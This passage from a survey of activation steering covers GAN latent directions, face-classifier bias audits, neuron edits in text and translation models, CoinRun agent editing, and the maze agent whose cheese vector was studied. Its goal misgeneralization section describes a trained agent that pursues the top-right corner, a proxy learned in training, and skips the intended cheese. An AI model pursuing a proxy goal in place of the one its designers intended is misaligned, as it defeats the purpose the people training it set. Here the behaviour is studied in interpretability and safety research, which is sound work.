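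In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) trained a set of directions to be easy to tell apart. Their program picks a direction at random, moves a latent vector along it by a random distance between −6 and 6, and generates the images before and after. A second network receives both images and predicts the direction and distance. Training adjusts the directions and this network together to reduce the network's errors. A direction that changes several things at once is easy to confuse with others, so training should favour directions that change one thing. They fixed the length of the directions at one because, without this limit, the directions grew so long that each turned nearly every image into the same picture, which made the prediction trivial.

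Eleven people with experience in machine learning or computer vision judged whether each direction had a consistent effect on a single, easily described feature. The table gives the share of positive judgements.

| Directions | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| One latent number at a time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
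| Learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Training helped greatly with digits and anime faces but hardly at all with celebrity faces, where random directions did about as well. On ImageNet, changing one latent number at a time worked almost as well as the learned directions, but the learned directions were more varied than the random ones. All the random ImageNet directions that people could interpret as geometric changes were versions of zoom, while the learned set included one that turned the background white and left the object alone. Voynov and Babenko used this direction to mark the outlines of objects in generated images, then trained a network on these outlines to find objects in real photographs. The network did about as well as other methods that relied on the same kind of labels.

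The quickest method generates no images at all. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, began with the first layer of a generator, which computes y = Az + b, where A holds its weights and b its biases. Adding αn to z gives

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

so the edit adds the same vector, αAn, to the layer's output whatever z is. If An is zero, the edit does nothing. Shen and Zhou therefore looked for the n of length one that makes An longest. Suppose A triples the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The step (1, 0) becomes (3, 0), the step (0, 1) stays as it is, and the method ranks (1, 0) first. In general the answers are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, which a computer finds in less than a second. According to *OptGAN* (2022), the method amounts roughly to principal component analysis of the weights, where GANSpace analyses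 latent vectors.

People who compared the two methods on StyleGAN faces preferred the weight-based edits 59% of the time. But the weight-based method found no direction for glasses. It searches for the largest changes, so it tends to miss properties that change little of the image, even important ones. The nearest match for glasses was its gender direction, which raised the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09.

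The calculation also guarantees a uniform effect only at the first layer. Later layers are non-linear, so the same added vector can change one image a lot and another not at all, as with the wrinkles.

### Curved paths

Everyone who adds αv moves in a straight line, and a long straight line eventually leaves the region where latent vectors normally lie. White had recommended arcs for blending two images. Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and Michaeli (2020), in *GAN "Steerability" without Optimization*, used them to follow a direction. From a starting vector z₀, their path towards a direction v of length one is

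z(φ) = ‖z₀‖ (u cos φ + v sin φ)

where u, also of length one, is the direction of the part of z₀ at right angles to v. The length of z stays constant as the angle φ grows. At 90° the path reaches ‖z₀‖v, the furthest point in the direction of v, and going on would undo the edit. In BigGAN the researchers rotated only the part of the latent vector that enters the first layer. The remaining part kept the other features of the image, so different images did not all end up the same.

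After five steps of zooming or shifting, images on the curved paths were more realistic than those on the straight paths, according to a standard score that compares generated images with photographs. The edits on the curved paths were only slightly weaker. By contrast, Jahanian and colleagues had found that their curved paths came closer to the requested zoom but gave less realistic images than straight ones.

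An arc keeps the length of z constant but still moves toward the same v from every starting point. Jahanian and colleagues argued that letting the direction depend on z would gain nothing. They reasoned that two steps of size α must have the same effect as one step of size 2α, so the direction must be the same at the start of both steps. This argument compares only points on the same path, so two different faces, which lie on different paths, could still need different directions. In *Enjoy Your Editing*, Zhuang, Koyejo and Schwing (2021) trained a network to choose a direction for each latent vector. They showed faces on which it added a smile where a single shared direction had failed.

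Khrulkov and colleagues let the direction change along the way as well. A small network f looks at the current position w and determines where to go next:

dw/dt = f(w) / ‖f(w)‖

Dividing by the length of f(w) keeps the speed constant. Training rewards paths that change the chosen attribute and penalizes them for changing any others. The researchers also trained straight paths in the same way to find out whether the curve itself helped. They asked 21 people which of two edits better showed the attribute and which better preserved the original. They collected about 1,000 answers each for faces and landscapes. The table gives the curved paths' lead in percentage points.

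| Curved paths compared with | Faces, attribute | Faces, original preserved | Landscapes, attribute | Landscapes, original preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier normals | +34 | +4 | +47 | −20 |
| Straight paths trained the same way | +10 | +5 | +48 | +31 |

For faces, most of the curved paths' lead over classifier normals came from better training rather than the curve, since straight paths with the same training did nearly as well. The curve made a large difference for landscapes. When the goal was lush vegetation, straight paths made the ground greener, while curved paths added trees and grass. The normals preserved landscapes better, but only because they often changed nothing. Straight paths were good enough for smiles and bushy eyebrows, which affect a small part of the face, but not for grey hair, which comes with changes to the whole face. Researchers had tested directions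 mostly on faces, so their results probably made straight paths look more widely useful than they are.

### Switching units on and off

All these edits change the generator's input. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, instead changed activations inside the generator, as Radford and colleagues had done to remove windows from images of bedrooms. A unit here is a group of activations, one for each position in the image, that all respond to the same pattern. To find out what each unit represents, the researchers used a segmentation network, which labels every part of a picture with the kind of object it shows. A unit that is active wherever the network finds trees may represent trees.

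A match of this kind is only a correlation, so they also switched units off and on and looked at the image that resulted. Switching off the units for an object could remove it from the scene, and switching them on could add it. In the notation of steering, setting unit k from its current value hₖ to a chosen value c is

h' = h + (c − hₖ)eₖ

where eₖ is 1 for that unit and 0 for all the others. Switching the unit off means c = 0. The direction is a single axis of the layer, and the coefficient depends on the image, as it does when one neutralizes a word vector.

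Bau and colleagues also found units that caused visible faults in the images, and repaired the images by switching these units off. Shen and colleagues repaired faulty faces by changing the generator's input instead. They labelled 4,000 faulty faces by hand, fitted a boundary between good and bad images, and moved the latent vectors of faulty faces towards the good side. Switching off a unit for every image changes the generator itself, so it is closer to what safety researchers later wanted to do, which was to remove an unwanted behaviour from a trained network without retraining it.

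Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many small steps, later replaced GANs as the leading image generators. In 2022 Kwon, Jeong and Uh showed that one could also edit a diffusion model's images consistently by adding directions to activations in the middle of its network.

### Auditing face classifiers

Researchers also used latent directions to test other networks for bias. The usual test compares a classifier's error rates on photographs of different groups of people. But the photographs may also differ in lighting, pose or hairstyle, and then the test cannot isolate the effect of a trait such as skin tone.

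Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, tested a classifier that detects smiles in celebrity faces. They generated a face, changed one characteristic by moving along a direction in latent space, and compared the classifier's outputs. If c is the classifier and v the direction, the quantity of interest is

c(G(z + αv)) − c(G(z))

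Changing a characteristic unrelated to smiling should leave this difference near zero, but the researchers found several that affected the predictions.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, extended the idea from pairs to sets of generated faces, which they called transects. The faces in a set vary in attributes such as gender and skin tone but otherwise match. The method also supplies enough examples of combinations that are rare in photograph collections. When they used transects to audit gender classifiers, they found a different pattern of bias from the one found with ordinary photographs.

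These audits appeared in 2019 and 2020, before the maze experiments of 2023, and they meet the definition of a safety tool because they test a network for unwanted behaviour. But the vector changed only the pictures the generator produced. The classifier under test processed those pictures as usual, so the audits could reveal a bias but not correct it.

Entangled directions can also make an audit misleading. The glasses direction for PGGAN raised the gender score by 0.37 and the glasses score by 0.24. An auditor might use it to test a smile detector that ignores glasses but finds fewer smiles on masculine faces. The detector's output would fall when the glasses appeared, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that it was biased against people who wear them. The effects of two attributes can also cancel, hiding a real bias. Projection helps only with attributes that the auditor measures, and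 in StyleGAN's w it barely changes the directions. A sounder check is to have people rate the edited faces for other visible changes before attributing the classifier's response to the intended one.

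## Edited text models and game-playing agents, 2017 to 2022

The audits of face classifiers changed the input pictures. From 2017, other researchers changed activations inside networks that write reviews, translate sentences or play video games, so that the networks responded differently to the same input. Others trained agents to follow instructions given as vectors that could be added together.

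### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) found a neuron (one position in a layer's list of activations) that tracks whether a product review is favourable, and used it to set the tone of new reviews. They were building on the 2013 discovery that a recurrent language model learns useful word vectors, and wanted to know whether a model that predicts text one character at a time would also learn something as abstract as sentiment.

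Their model was a version of the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that keeps a running summary made of numbers, 4,096 in this case. At each step, it multiplies each number by a separate "gate", a value between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the number to keep. The model trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion bytes, to predict the next byte, which in English is usually one letter. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

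The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the model and trained a simple classifier on its final state. One neuron contributed noticeably more than the others, and it held nearly all of the model's information about sentiment. A threshold on this neuron alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 neurons.

To see whether the neuron also affected the model's writing, the researchers held it at a fixed value while the model generated text, which is the same edit as switching on a unit in an image generator. The model wrote "Best hammock ever!" with the neuron held at +1 and "A waste of time and money." with it held at −1.

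The evidence for this effect is ten printed samples, five for each setting. Radford and colleagues drew them at random but did not measure how often the tone matched the setting. Three of the five negative reviews open with praise, such as "Great little item." The researchers thought this might reflect the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. Because of this imbalance, an unedited model would probably write mostly favourable reviews anyway, so the negative samples are more informative than the positive ones.

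They could not explain why sentiment had ended up in one neuron, but suggested that the model might track sentiment because it helps to predict the rest of a review. They also suggested that an LSTM may tend to store a property in one number, rather than spread it over many, because its gates act on each number separately. The result depended on the training text, they stressed, and they did not expect a model trained on novels to represent the sentiment of a product review exactly.

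### Tense, number and gender in translation

The first success rates for edits of this kind came from machine translation. *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) is by Anthony Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, a different group from David Bau's, which wrote *GAN Dissection*. Anthony Bau's group trained LSTM models on United Nations documents to translate English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, and a few more models to reproduce the English. In each model, an encoder turns every English word into 500 activations, and a decoder writes the output from them.

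The researchers first looked for important neurons without using labels. They reasoned that separately trained models would all learn whatever matters for translation, so a neuron with close counterparts in other models is probably important. To check this, they set neurons to zero and measured the drop in BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. Erasing the 50 highest-ranked neurons of an English–Spanish model lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the 50 lowest-ranked lowered it by only 2 or 3. Importance was even more concentrated in directions that combined many neurons, where erasing the top five lowered BLEU by about 15 points.

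One neuron in an English–Arabic model tracked verb tense. Its activation was positive for *recognizes* and negative for *published* and the irregular verb *held*. The neuron had strong counterparts in most of the other translation models but only weak ones in the models that copied English. Translating into most of these languages requires choosing a tense, but a model can copy a verb without representing its tense separately.

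For the control experiment, the researchers chose the neurons that best predicted a property of the translated word. They ran the encoder as usual, then replaced the neuron's activation for the word they wanted to change. The new value, c, lay on the line through two averages:

c = μ₁ + β(μ₂ − μ₁)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average for the property the word has, such as past tense, and μ₂ is its average for the desired property, such as present tense. With β = 1 the neuron takes the typical value for the new property, and a larger β overshoots it. The edit uses a difference in means for a single neuron. An edit counted as successful if an automatic tagger found the desired property in the corresponding word of the translation. The table gives the best results for English into Spanish.

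| Change | Neurons edited | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Editing the neuron nearly always removed a verb's original tense but was less reliable at producing the new one. Of 1,225 past-tense verbs, 820 changed to the present and 85 stayed in the past, while most of the others came out as words with no tense. In the opposite direction, 256 of 3,235 present-tense verbs stayed in the present and 1,363 lost their tense.

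The translations lost about 2 BLEU points at the best success rate. Some of that loss is unavoidable because even a perfect change of tense moves the sentence away from the reference translation. Larger edits did more damage. With the neuron for number set to 0.125, the Spanish for "the interested parties" correctly became singular, *La parte interesada*. At 0.5 it became *Gran útil*, which is singular but meaningless.

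The required values also varied between languages. In one set of hand-picked examples, a value of magnitude 1 was enough to change the tense in Russian, but Chinese needed 50. Chinese does not usually mark tense, so the decoder rarely needed this neuron to translate correctly. An LSTM neuron's output normally lies between −1 and 1, so 50 is far outside the range the decoder received in training.

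Bau and colleagues hoped such edits could reduce bias. They pointed to Google Translate, which turned gender-neutral Turkish sentences into "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". But gender was the property they controlled least well, and editing more than five neurons did not help. They suspected gender was spread over more neurons than tense was. They tested the edits on United Nations text and did not measure whether biased translations became less common.

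### Correcting a sentence with a probe

A probe can find a direction for a property that is spread over many neurons. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to correct a language model as it processed a sentence. The model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons, and the task was to choose the right form of a verb. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the verb must agree with *estimate*, four words earlier. A plural noun between a singular subject and its verb can lead the model to choose the wrong form.

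The researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. A probe on the second layer's memory was correct 91% of the time on average for sentences where the model chose the right verb, but only 65% of the time where it chose the wrong one. The difference was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun appeared, so the researchers intervened there.

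They stopped the model after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct answer, and calculated how the activations would have to change to reduce the probe's error E. They took a small step in that direction and let the model continue:

h' = h − η ∂E/∂h, with η = 0.5

For the most common kind of linear probe, logistic regression, this turns out to be the addition of a vector. Such a probe computes the probability of a plural as p = σ(w · h + b). Let y be 1 if the correct answer is plural and 0 if it is singular. With the usual error function, ∂E/∂h is (p − y)w, so

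h' = h + η(y − p)w

This is h' = h + αv, where v is the probe's weight vector w and α = η(y − p). With η = 0.5 and a plural subject (y = 1), α is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the probe gives a plural a probability of 0.2. If the probe gives it 0.98, α is 0.01 and the edit hardly changes anything. For a singular subject (y = 0), α is negative.

Without the edit, the model slightly preferred the wrong verb in the example sentence, scoring *suggest* at −5.70 and *suggests* at −5.75. With the edit, it preferred the correct verb, scoring *suggest* at −6.44 and *suggests* at −5.69, and its predictions for the words in between hardly changed. Probes also decoded grammatical number more accurately for the rest of the sentence, even from the gates, which the researchers had not edited directly. The model therefore carried the correction forward through the sentence and used it when predicting the verb.

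Over the whole test set, accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense. Giulianelli and colleagues called the effect on the verbs very large, but the test set had only 41 ordinary sentences, each with nine nonsense versions. The gains amount to three more correct answers out of 41 and 18 more out of 369.

The method's formula also includes y, the correct answer for each sentence, so using it requires already knowing what the model is supposed to work out. The experiment is therefore more useful for testing whether the model uses the information that the probe reads than for repairing the model.

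They also found that a probe trained on the activations at the subject worked poorly a few words later, although the model still had the information. The model represented the subject's number (singular or plural) in one way at the noun and in another way between the noun and the verb. A fixed steering vector measured at one word may therefore fail at another word of the same sentence.

### Neurons and directions today

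Editing a neuron and adding a direction are closely related. In a transformer, the feedforward block of each layer computes

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

and adds o to the running vector. Here aₖ is the activation of neuron k, and vₖ is a fixed vector that the neuron's output weights define. Raising aₖ by δ adds δvₖ to the running vector, so it amounts to steering with vₖ. The difference is that a researcher who edits single neurons can choose only from the vectors that training happened to assign to them, while a researcher who works with directions can use any combination.

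For several years most researchers thought the neurons' own vectors were a poor choice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on the AI company Anthropic's blog, lists three reasons: a single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, representations seem to change from one layer to the next, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

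They tested these objections by looking at what each neuron adds to the output, whereas much earlier work had looked at what makes it fire. One neuron fires on text about the password cracker John the Ripper and on text about the fourth Gospel, which are unrelated topics, but it adds *John* in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. The objection about facts was partly right, since making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

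In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the input determines how much of vₖ the network adds. They report that neurons steer language models about as well as trained methods do. This makes it seem less likely that the sentiment neuron was a lucky accident, although it came from an LSTM and these results come from transformers.

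Cammarata (2026) similarly argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in current models are understandable. His colleagues at Goodfire support this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one large model at every step, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) objected in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that this figure came from one model. Among 23 open models, the largest Gemma 3 model needed to keep 21.5% of its neurons to stay within the same error, and the smallest needed 37.9%. The largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per word or word fragment as the smallest. Each neuron may therefore be easy to understand while the number that matter at any moment grows with model size. There is also contrary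 evidence from image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, directions from principal component analysis gave more complete and more understandable explanations than single neurons did.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four coefficients. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated one. These results show that a vector's effect at one coefficient need not predict its effect at another. But Hewitt optimized the vectors to behave this way, so the results don't show how an ordinary difference in means usually behaves.

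### Agents trained to follow vector arithmetic

Researchers working on agents first used vector arithmetic to give instructions. In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017) built an agent for a three-dimensional world based on the game Minecraft. It received a 64-by-64-pixel image and a task such as "pick up, pig". The network turned the task into an embedding φ, combined φ with features it computed from the image, and chose an action. The researchers trained the agent on only some combinations of action and object and wanted it to carry out the others too.

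Their solution was to require parallelograms. If actions and objects are independent, the step from one object to another should be the same for every action:

φ(visit, pig) − φ(visit, cat) ≈ φ(pick up, pig) − φ(pick up, cat)

They wrote this into the training objective. With Δ(A, B) = φ(A) − φ(B), one term penalizes any mismatch in a valid analogy A : B :: C : D:

average of ‖Δ(A, B) − Δ(C, D)‖²

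The network could reduce this term to zero by giving every task the same embedding. To prevent that, a second term penalizes different tasks whose embeddings are too close together, and a third penalizes pairs of tasks that are not analogous but whose embeddings differ by nearly the same vector.

The agent succeeded at more than 97% of its training tasks with or without the analogy terms, but the terms made a large difference on tasks it had not seen in training.

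| Unseen tasks | Without analogy terms | With analogy terms |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of action and object | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| "Interact with" a new object | 2.2% | 99.7% |
| New numbers of repetitions | 24.9% | 94.5% |

In the second row, "interact with" meant picking up objects from one group and transforming objects from another, and the agent could not tell which group a new object belonged to by looking at it. The researchers provided this information by allowing analogies only within a group. The agent did not work out the groups for itself, but the result shows that designers can use the analogy terms to pass their knowledge on to it.

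The first row shows that useful parallelograms do not always form when training doesn't require them. Word vectors formed them without that requirement, but the agent trained without the analogy terms failed at about two thirds of the new combinations. One likely reason is that three actions and seven kinds of object make at most 21 tasks, whereas each word vector has to fit its relations with tens of thousands of other words.

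Oh and colleagues used the arithmetic only during training. Once trained, the agent received an ordinary task and computed its embedding, and nobody added or subtracted anything. Devin, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Plan Arithmetic*, went further and added vectors to give an agent new commands. Their agent learned by one-shot imitation, which means that it sees a single demonstration of a task and then has to do the same task itself. A network turns the demonstration into a "compositional plan vector", which represents the whole task as the sum of its subtasks:

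v(task) = v(subtask 1) + v(subtask 2) + …

Devin and colleagues used vectors to represent an agent's tasks. They did not have to label the subtasks or tell the agent how they fit together. Adding the vectors of two tasks made the agent perform both with no further training, which they compared with the arithmetic of word2vec. The vectors also let the agent carry out tasks that chained together twice as many skills as any task in its training.

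Here, adding a vector does change the agent's behavior, but a plan vector is an instruction that the policy was trained to follow. Adding two plan vectors is more like joining two sentences of a prompt than like changing how a network responds to its input.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited a game-playing agent that had not been trained for such arithmetic. In the game, CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava pits to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level afresh, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. A later version of CoinRun is part of Procgen, a collection of games that also includes the maze used in the 2023 experiments.

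The agent was a convolutional network, a type that applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. It had no memory, so it chose each action based on a single image. It computed a probability for each action and a value, which was its estimate of future reward. The agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin, so the value was roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level, with a small deduction for delay.

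The researchers looked for directions that mattered to the agent's value estimate, identified what these represented, and then deleted them, rather than searching for an edit that would make the agent fail. They focused on the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels, each with one activation per position in the picture.

They started by measuring how much each activation contributed to the value, a calculation called attribution. Let a be the activations of the layer and F the rest of the network, so that the value is F(a). If F were simply 3a₁ − 2a₂ and the activations were (1, 2), the contributions would be 3 and −4. In a real network the effect of an activation changes as it grows. The method therefore averages the slope of F along a straight path from zero to the actual activations:

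contribution = a × (average of ∇F(ta) for t from 0 to 1)

The multiplication is element by element, and the contributions add up exactly to F(a) − F(0). Coins usually contribute positively and enemies negatively.

The researchers calculated contributions for a few thousand pictures and compressed them with non-negative matrix factorization, which represents a large table as a sum of a few recurring patterns. Each pattern is a direction v in the space of the 32 channels. To interpret each direction, they looked at the pieces of game pictures that activated it most. One direction responded to buzzsaws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left. Compressing the activations themselves the same way gave less useful directions, because it also picked up features that didn't affect the agent's prospects.

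The researchers could use these directions to explain some of the agent's mistakes. At one point, the agent's value estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step because the network mistook the agent's crouching, grey-blue figure for a buzzsaw.

The researchers tested their interpretation of the directions by removing one, v, with the formula that neutralized word vectors, applied at every position in the image. They built the edit into the weights of the next layer. If that layer computes Wh from the activations h, and P is the matrix that removes v, then W(Ph) = (WP)h, so replacing W with WP has the same effect as editing the activations every time. Each direction nearly coincided with a single channel, so removing it was almost the same as switching that channel off. The method came from Cammarata, who argued six years later for studying single neurons.

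The researchers ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed. The last row shows the unedited agent in a game where the buzzsaws were invisible.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
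| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common, while other failures stayed at the same level or fell slightly. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies was a little less precise. Collisions with those enemies became 29 times as common, but collisions with right-moving enemies also became eight times as common. The researchers point out that enemies can turn round, so some of the right-moving enemies may have been moving left when the agent failed to detect them.

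This is much stronger evidence than printed samples. It covers thousands of levels and counts side effects separately. Success can be measured directly in the game, whereas checking edits to GANs had required a second network.

The last row shows that the edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. An agent that could not see them at all would die on them in about 32% of levels, and the edited agent did so in about 13%, which is about two fifths of the way to complete blindness. Repeating the procedure raised this to about half before the agent's other abilities suffered. The researchers concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Similarly, deleting the gender direction from word vectors left much of the information about gender in place.

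The directions also depended on varied training. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels, two researchers judged on average 20% of the features to be interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. The agents trained on 100,000 levels also completed over 99% of new levels, compared with 62 to 64% for those trained on 100. Hilton and colleagues suggested that a network forms understandable features at a given level of abstraction only if its training is varied enough at that level. They called this "diversity hypothesis" highly unproven, partly because the judges could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. Jahanian and colleagues had found something similar in image generators, where a direction could change a property further if that property varied more in the training photographs.

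### Trained arithmetic and discovered directions

Vector arithmetic worked best in networks trained to support it. Designers have to build in that requirement before training, and it covers only the properties they thought of, so it is little help when a finished network does something unwanted. The experiments relevant to that problem found neurons or directions that training had not required, and steering with them had only partial effects.

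Few of these researchers were looking for a safety tool. Radford and colleagues wanted better representations of text, and changed the sentiment neuron to see what the model would write. Giulianelli and colleagues wanted to know how a model tracks grammar. Oh and colleagues, like Devin and colleagues, wanted agents that could do more tasks. The translation researchers came closer to a safety goal, because they hoped to reduce gender bias.

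Only Hilton and colleagues were motivated by concern about the future of AI. They expected reinforcement learning to be part of increasingly influential systems, and wanted people to be able to examine them and understand how they might fail. But they used the edit to check their understanding of the agent, and it made the agent worse at the game. They left open, among other questions, whether editing could improve a model rather than only degrade it.

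The two approaches to agents had not yet been combined. Devin and colleagues added vectors to make an agent do something new, but they had trained the agent to respond to those vectors. Hilton and colleagues discovered directions and only deleted them. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues added vectors to the activations of an ordinary language model, though they had to optimize a new vector for each sentence. None of these groups recorded an agent's activations in two situations, subtracted one set from the other, and used the difference to change where the agent went.

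## The maze-solving policy, 2023

In early 2023, Mini and colleagues steered an agent that guides a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese, and made the mouse pass the cheese by. Other researchers had built the agent to demonstrate a fault, and Mini and colleagues wanted to find out what goals it had learned.

### An agent that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a version of the Procgen maze game in which the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they later put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner, though it still navigated new mazes competently. Going to the cheese and going to the corner had earned the same reward during training, so the reward could not teach the agent to prefer the cheese, which was the intended goal.

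Two visible features can create the same ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

They distinguished this fault from incompetence by asking whether the agent's path τ is more probable if the agent pursues some reward function R or if it follows some fixed rule d without a goal.

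p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules d

Here η is the probability assigned in advance to each reward function or rule. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little of the intended reward in a new environment and p_agent is on average greater than p_device. Langosco and colleagues computed these sums for a small grid world. They found a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading competently to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, compared with 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed. The sums are too large to compute for the mazes, so there they inferred the goal from where the mouse went.

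They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random inside a square region in the top-right corner. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they still relied on its usual location until the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues chose from 15 of these agents, with regions from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares, and mainly studied the 5-by-5 agent. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese.

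Even in training, the cheese was not always exactly in the corner, so a mouse that stopped there would often have missed cheese a few squares away. In the discussion of their post, Mini and colleagues argued that the agent could not have learned a single goal that maximized its reward, because such an agent would always go to the cheese. They thought it had learned several goals, each active in particular situations. This idea is part of shard theory, a hypothesis about how training forms an agent's values. One reader doubted that anyone expected training to select so strictly for reward.

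The network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights and biases. It takes a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and gives a probability for each of five actions: up, down, left, right or staying put. It has no memory. The mazes measure between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 squares, and the smaller ones sit in the middle of the picture with solid wall around them. The mouse always starts at the bottom left. The mazes have no loops, so exactly one direct path connects any two squares.

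Most of the layers belong to residual blocks, which add what they compute to their own input:

x' = x + Conv(ReLU(Conv(ReLU(x))))

Conv is a convolutional layer, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. All the edits described below act just after one of these blocks, about halfway through the network. The block's output has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. Positions in each grid correspond roughly to positions in the picture.

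### What predicts the choice

Mini and colleagues studied the agent's choices in mazes where it had to choose between heading to the cheese and heading to the top-right corner. In these mazes, the paths to the two begin together and separate at a "decision square". The researchers generated 10,000 mazes and dropped those without a decision square or with the cheese inside the 5-by-5 training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

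Three distances raised the accuracy to 82.4%. The researchers fitted a logistic regression of the form

P(cheese) = σ(b − w₁d₁ − w₂d₂ − w₃d₃)

where d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese. All three weights came out positive, so the agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances grew. The table shows how much accuracy depended on each one.

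| Distances used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner (d₁) | 75.9% |
| Without steps to cheese (d₂) | 81.9% |
| Without straight line to cheese (d₃) | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner had the most effect on whether the mouse went for it. In one maze the mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese near the corner, while in another it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start. If training favoured quick rewards, one would expect the number of steps to matter more.

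The effect of straight-line distance is more surprising because this distance doesn't affect how soon the mouse can reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues took the effect as a sign that the agent responds to how close the cheese looks in the picture. The evidence for this is thin. Leaving the distance out lowered the prediction accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and when they repeated the analysis on 13 of the agents, its weight was zero for three and had the opposite sign for one. They were also more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps.

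The regression was still wrong in more than one maze in six. Sometimes the mouse settled in a dead end on the right-hand side instead of going to the cheese or the corner. A simple competition between two goals therefore doesn't fully describe the agent.

### The cheese vector

To compute the cheese vector for a maze, the researchers ran the network on two pictures with the mouse on its starting square, one with the cheese and one without it:

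v = h(cheese, start) − h(no cheese, start)

They then subtracted v at every step as the mouse moved around the same maze. With the mouse on square s, the edited activations are

h' = h(cheese, s) − v

On the starting square, this gives the activations for a maze without cheese. For other squares, write c(s) for the cheese's contribution when the mouse is on s, which is h(cheese, s) − h(no cheese, s). Then v is c(start), and

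h' = h(no cheese, s) + [c(s) − c(start)]

The bracket is an error term. If the cheese contributed the same numbers wherever the mouse stood, the error would be zero and the subtraction would have the same effect as deleting the cheese from the image. In a non-linear network, the contribution can change as the mouse moves.

The network's design limits the error because each convolutional layer passes information only a short distance. According to Mini and colleagues, a pixel in the middle of the picture can affect only 10 by 10 of the 16 by 16 positions in each channel at this layer. If the mouse and the cheese are more than about ten positions, or 16 maze squares, apart horizontally or vertically, no activation depends on both. When that holds for both the starting square and s, the error is exactly zero. But this is possible only in large mazes, and the mouse is usually closer to the cheese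 when it has to choose.

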